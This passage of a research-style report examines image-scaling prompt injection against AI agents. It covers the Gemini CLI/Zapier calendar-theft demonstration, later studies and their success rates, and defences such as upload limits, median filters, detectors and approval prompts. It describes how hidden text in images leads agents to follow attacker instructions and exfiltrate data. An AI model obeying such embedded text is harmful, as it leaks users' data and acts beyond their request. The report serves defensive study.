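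The need for tailoring is less of an obstacle than it looks. An attacker can fingerprint a product from their own account, without access to the model's internals or to any victim's computer. If the product treats everyone's images alike, one finished image could then work against many users. The amount of work therefore depends more on the number of products targeted than on the number of victims.

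Finding suitable victims is harder. For the calendar theft to work, a person had to use Gemini CLI, connect it to Zapier, give Zapier access to both a calendar and an email account, leave the trust setting on, and upload the attacker's image. An attacker usually cannot tell from outside who meets these conditions. They could post the image widely and wait, but most people who opened it would not be at risk of this theft.

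The attack may not require the user to upload an image. Google explains that an MCP tool can return an image in its result. Gemini CLI passes the image to the model and shows the user a short summary saying that an image arrived. An agent that fetched a web page or shared document might therefore receive an altered image that its user never chose. Trail of Bits did not demonstrate this, and the image would still have to remain intact through any processing along the way. If it did, the attack would be considerably more dangerous, since the victim would not have to handle the file.

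People also disagree about what to blame. Image scaling is one candidate because it hides the instructions unusually well. Safer scaling would prevent that, but attackers could still hide text in other ways, as Goodside did with off-white letters, or rely on users not looking closely.

The trust setting explains more of the harm in the calendar case. If Gemini CLI had asked for approval, the attack would have worked only if the user approved the action after the model followed the hidden text. Zapier, which later said its service can act in more than 9,000 apps, removed that check by default. This is the strongest reason to see the demonstration as a configuration failure, but it does not explain the other five results, because Trail of Bits does not report a similar setting in any of them.

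Besides scaling, all six results involve a model that treats text in a picture as a request from its user. Trail of Bits emphasizes this problem most. It criticizes coding agents for insecure defaults and a lack of systematic defences, and it wants products to stop text in an image from triggering sensitive actions without the user's consent. On this view, Zapier's setting was one example of a wider habit of giving agents broad permissions before they can reliably distinguish their user's instructions from anyone else's.

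## Later tests and defences

Trail of Bits showed that its attack could work but not how often. Two research groups have since published success rates, but neither set of rates is a good guide to how well the attack would work against current products.

### Chameleon

The higher rates come from Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*. They tested two versions of their program against a single model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 20 images and five prompts. They report 100 trials for each version, presumably one for each combination of image and prompt. One version succeeded in 87 trials and the other in 91.

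Their definition of success is loose. A trial counted if "the injected prompt or adversarial goal was achieved", and they report identical figures, 87% and 91%, for how often the model gave an unintended classification or response. A success may therefore have been only a wrong answer about, for example, whether to approve or reject something, which is a much weaker result than following a written instruction to email someone's calendar. They also don't report how often Gemini gave unintended answers about the unaltered images.

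The abstract gives different numbers, with a success rate of 84.5% against 32.1% for attacks that do not adapt to the model. The results section has no such baseline and compares only the two versions of the program. The abstract also says that decision-making accuracy on multi-step tasks fell by over 45%, but the results section includes no matching experiment.

Zeeshan and Satti call their changes imperceptible but did not test this with human viewers. Their distance measure works out to an average change of about 18 to 22 brightness levels out of 255, and 50 to 56 in the worst cases. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues treated a change below about 14 levels as a close match and one above about 45 as a failed attack.

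The success rate was between 86% and 92% with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. Customers can't choose the scaling method that Google's servers use, so the researchers presumably scaled the images themselves for this comparison. If so, the comparison doesn't show that Google's own scaling would have revealed a hidden prompt.

### Text that forms part of the scene

Yiheng Zhao, Runze Ji and colleagues used a stricter test in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. A model had to miss an instruction in a 512 × 512 image and then recover it from a 64 × 64 copy. Their 300 cases combined 30 short instructions with 10 heavily textured scenes, such as a pile of clothes or a snowy forest. An image generator built the letters into the scene, whereas Anamorpher adjusts selected pixels in a finished picture.

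The researchers shrank the images, sent both sizes to four commercial models, and asked each model to describe the image and any text in it. A fifth model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the descriptions with the hidden instruction without seeing the image.

| Model | Success at 64 × 64 | Success at 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.33% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.67% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.67% | 17.7% |
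| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.33% | 7.0% |
| Average | 58.75% | 17.68% |

An existing image generator designed to work patterns into scenes reached 41.08% at the smallest size, and an ordinary one reached 13.34%. The new method did better, but a fair part of the effect was possible without it.

The average fell to 6.85% at 224 × 224 and 5.60% at 336 × 336. A 64 × 64 image is about the size of an icon, and a product that shrank photographs that far would be of little use for reading documents or screens. The 58.75% figure therefore comes from a stress test, as the researchers say. It also measures whether the models could read the hidden text rather than whether they would obey it, because they had been asked to report any text they saw.

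A second experiment tested whether web agents would follow the hidden instruction. Two agents, one running on Gemini 3 Flash and the other on GPT-4o, had to complete a task on a page containing an altered image, some harmless controls and ten elements belonging to the attacker. Gemini reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of runs, up from 37.33% in the baseline condition, and GPT-4o in 30.33%, up from 12.67%. But Gemini took an action that served the attacker in only 4.00% of runs, against a baseline of 2.33%, and GPT-4o in only 3.67%, against 1.67%. If each rate covers all 300 cases, that is 12 runs against 7 for Gemini and 11 against 5 for GPT-4o, differences that could easily be chance. The task instructions included looking for hidden text, which should have made the attack easier.

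Neither study covers the current leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are newer than the ones tested. Neither repeats the calendar theft or measures how often it would succeed.

### Other media and real attackers

Morozova and Hussain extended the idea beyond image scaling in their talk at Black Hat Europe 2025. According to Trail of Bits' abstract, the talk covered audio transformations, dithering and other processing steps that could carry a prompt injection. Dithering imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, which can change how fine detail looks. Audio can alias much as images do when software lowers a recording's sampling rate without filtering it first, which turns high frequencies into lower ones that were not in the original. The firm's August post had listed voice systems and dithering as future work. The abstract gives no success rates for audio or dithering,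 and it names only the products from the image attack.

No one appears to have reported a real attacker using image scaling. The published cases are all researchers' demonstrations and experiments. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because the altered image looks normal and a company that stores only the original upload would have nothing obviously suspicious on file.

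Attackers have easier options, though. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examines text on the code-hosting site GitHub that is hidden on the web page but visible to an agent reading the raw file. As with image scaling, the model sees something a person doesn't, but the attacker doesn't need to know anything about scaling software.

### Upload limits and previews

Trail of Bits' first recommendation is to limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. If the model receives the same pixels the user sees, scaling cannot introduce anything the user did not see. This stops both Anamorpher's images and the textured scenes, without the need to work out which scaling method is safe.

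The limit on image dimensions has to match the size the model finally receives. Capping uploads in an app does little if the model provider's servers shrink the images again. On some devices, scaling is also unavoidable. Trail of Bits notes that phones and other small devices more often require a fixed image size.

The main drawback is inconvenience. Someone with a large photograph has to crop or shrink it before uploading, and small print in a scanned contract may become unreadable, though the model would also have lost that detail if the product had shrunk the image. Hidden text might still emerge when the user shrinks the file, but it would appear on the user's own screen.

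When a product does transform an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the result, even in command-line programs and developer tools. This preview would expose the message in the Gemini CLI demonstration to anyone who looked. It would not help when an agent collects images from web pages while its user is away, or when a company processes thousands of files automatically. Off-white text on a white background would also look blank in an accurate preview.

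### Safer scaling and pixel filters

Developers who have to shrink images can use a method that uses every pixel, which forces an attacker to make larger and more visible changes. Quiring and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 600 pairs of photographs, a standard image classifier (VGG19) and 36 volunteers who looked for hidden pictures.

In their tests, attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods still produced the wrong image after shrinking, in 87% of cases for bilinear and in all cases for bicubic. But the volunteers always spotted the hidden picture in the full-size image, because Pillow's wide kernels made it impossible to conceal. When the researchers limited how many pixels the attack could alter freely, to make it less visible, it failed every time against bilinear scaling and succeeded once in 120 attempts against bicubic. That one image still showed obvious traces.

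Area scaling, the plain average, also held up. The researchers designed two new attacks for it, one that changed all the pixels slightly and one that changed as few as possible. Both always produced the desired small image but largely overwrote the original. The second typically had to change about half the pixels, and never fewer than 28%. Choosing an original that already resembled the hidden picture did not help enough to conceal it.

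Averaging leaves some of the attack behind. Averaging a row of pixels with values 0, 200, 200 and 200 gives 150, which is darker than most of the row. Such remnants no longer produced the attacker's chosen label, but they sometimes kept the classifier from giving the right one. Averaging can also blur detail that the model needs.

The same researchers therefore built a filter that repairs the image before scaling. It finds the pixels that the scaling method will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbours, excluding any neighbours that the method will also use. In the row above, the dark pixel becomes 200 and the attack disappears. The filter blocked every attack in the test and restored the original label for at least 99.6% of the altered images. It left the label unchanged for about 99% of ordinary images.

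A faster version copies a random neighbour instead of calculating the median. It also blocked the attacks, but restored the right label less often, in 88% to 98% of cases depending on the scaling method. It reduced accuracy on ordinary images by a similar amount. Both filters took far less time than running the classifier, but the median filter's work grows with the square of the scaling ratio, so very large uploads need a lot of computation.

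An attacker who knows about the median filter can also alter the neighbouring pixels. The filter kept working until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood, but changing even 20% left clear marks.

These results are strong, but they address a narrower problem than the one Trail of Bits raised. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *The Interplay Between Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Systems*, pointed out that earlier tests assumed an attacker who wants scaling to produce a clean picture of something else. They attacked the scaling step and the classifier together, so the small image only had to contain a slight disturbance that made the classifier misread it. This evaded four of the five scaling defences they tested. They recommended fixing the underlying vulnerabilities rather than defending against particular attacks.

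Averaging can make hidden writing much fainter without removing it. In the earlier example of a black area with a few brighter pixels, it darkens the background from 85 to 15 while the letters stay near 0. Quiring and colleagues worked with photographs and a classifier, so they did not test whether a model that reads text could make out black letters on dark grey. Goodside's off-white message suggests that some models might.

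Averaging does not stop attacks that use the textured scenes. In a separate test on 100 of those images with an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, Zhao and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 68% of the time without any defence and 67% with area scaling. A median filter, blurring, compression and random masking made no real difference either. These images do not rely on aliasing, which is what area scaling prevents. The letters probably survive because they consist of broad patches of light and dark, which averaging preserves while it removes the fine texture around them.

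### Detecting altered images

A detector can reject a suspicious image or reveal an attempted attack, whereas safer scaling may block an attack but gives no warning of it. Quiring and colleagues compared detection methods in 2023, adjusting each to raise a false alarm on about 1% of ordinary images.

Their frequency methods look for regularly spaced pixel changes. The attacker has to alter pixels at the spacing the scaling software samples, which produces peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum. The defender knows the scaling settings, and so can calculate where those peaks would appear. When an attack replaced the whole downscaled image, the best such method identified all the test images correctly, with no false alarms. An older test that counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum did no better than guessing, because ordinary photographs contain peaks too.

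Other methods compare the uploaded image with a processed copy, such as one shrunk and re-enlarged, as in the 2019 paper, or one repaired with a median filter. The median-filter method reached 99.8% accuracy on whole-image attacks, but fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, when the attack added only a small black square. Checking the image patch by patch raised accuracy to about 76%, while the best frequency method reached 90%.

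Anamorpher's images probably fall somewhere between these two cases, since they change only the dark areas. Frequency methods did best against ordinary attacks but failed once the attacker adapted to them, whereas the comparisons remained robust. Quiring and colleagues recommend using both. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless images a day would still wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

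Unlike these detectors, ScaleGuard, which Zhao and colleagues built for their textured scenes, uses a model to read the image. The model looks for text in the 512-pixel image and in nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three scaling methods. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text appears consistently in the small copies but not in the large one.

On 70 attack images, ScaleGuard cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. The researchers then retrained their attack to get past ScaleGuard and tested it on 40 new images, where the defence cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. Under a stricter way of judging success, this second reduction was too small to rule out chance. ScaleGuard rejected none of the harmless images in either test, but with only 70 in the larger set, the true false-alarm rate could be around 4%. It needs ten readings of every image, and the researchers did not measure the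 delay.

ScaleGuard checks for inconsistencies between sizes, so it does not detect a message that is readable at every size. Zeeshan and Satti also recommend this kind of check but did not test one.

### Limiting what hidden text can do

Trail of Bits ranks secure agent design above all of these measures. It argues that looking for the least vulnerable scaling method is not a robust approach, partly because scaling attacks are not limited to the three common methods. This is consistent with Quiring and colleagues' good results with area scaling. Area scaling is a sound way to stop someone hiding one photograph inside another, but it can't stop a model from following instructions in text that reaches it by another route.

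In GhostCommit, a proof-of-concept attack from July 2026, the academic ASSET Research Group placed instructions in an image and pointed to it from a project's AGENTS.md file, which gives guidance to coding agents. An agent then followed the instructions during a later task, according to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026). The attack does not require the image to change when it is scaled down, so neither a perfect scaling method nor a detector that compares the image before and after scaling would help.

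Trail of Bits recommends that products ask for the user's approval before any input, especially text in an image, can trigger a sensitive tool call. This check works no matter how the attacker hid the text. Zapier's trust setting removed it in the calendar theft. Approval can't prevent a false summary or a bad recommendation, because neither requires a tool call.

It also depends on the product requesting approval for the right actions. Fetching a web page looks harmless, yet Ayush Paul used web addresses to extract a user's name from Claude. If the product requests approval for everything, people have to approve dozens of routine steps and may stop reading the requests or choose to always allow them. A skilled attacker can also choose a plausible action. If the user has just asked the agent to email a colleague, a request to approve another email may not stand out.

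A stricter design prevents untrusted content from choosing actions. One version, named in the Black Hat abstract, is the action selector pattern. The model matches the user's request to an entry on a fixed list of actions and does not receive the results, so they can't influence what happens next. Suppose a user uploads a picture and asks what it shows. The program selects "describe this image" from the typed request alone and passes the picture to a model without tools. Text hidden in the picture could spoil the description, but it couldn't open the calendar because the model reading it can't call the calendar tool.

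A strict action selector makes an agent less capable. The agent can't read something and then decide what to do next, such as working through an error message in a screenshot or following the directions on a form, which is much of an agent's appeal. Developers can relax the rule by letting an image supply details but not choose the action. For example, an agent could take the date from a photographed invitation and add it to the calendar, with the program limiting it in advance to creating an event. An attacker could still give the agent the wrong date but couldn't make it send an email.
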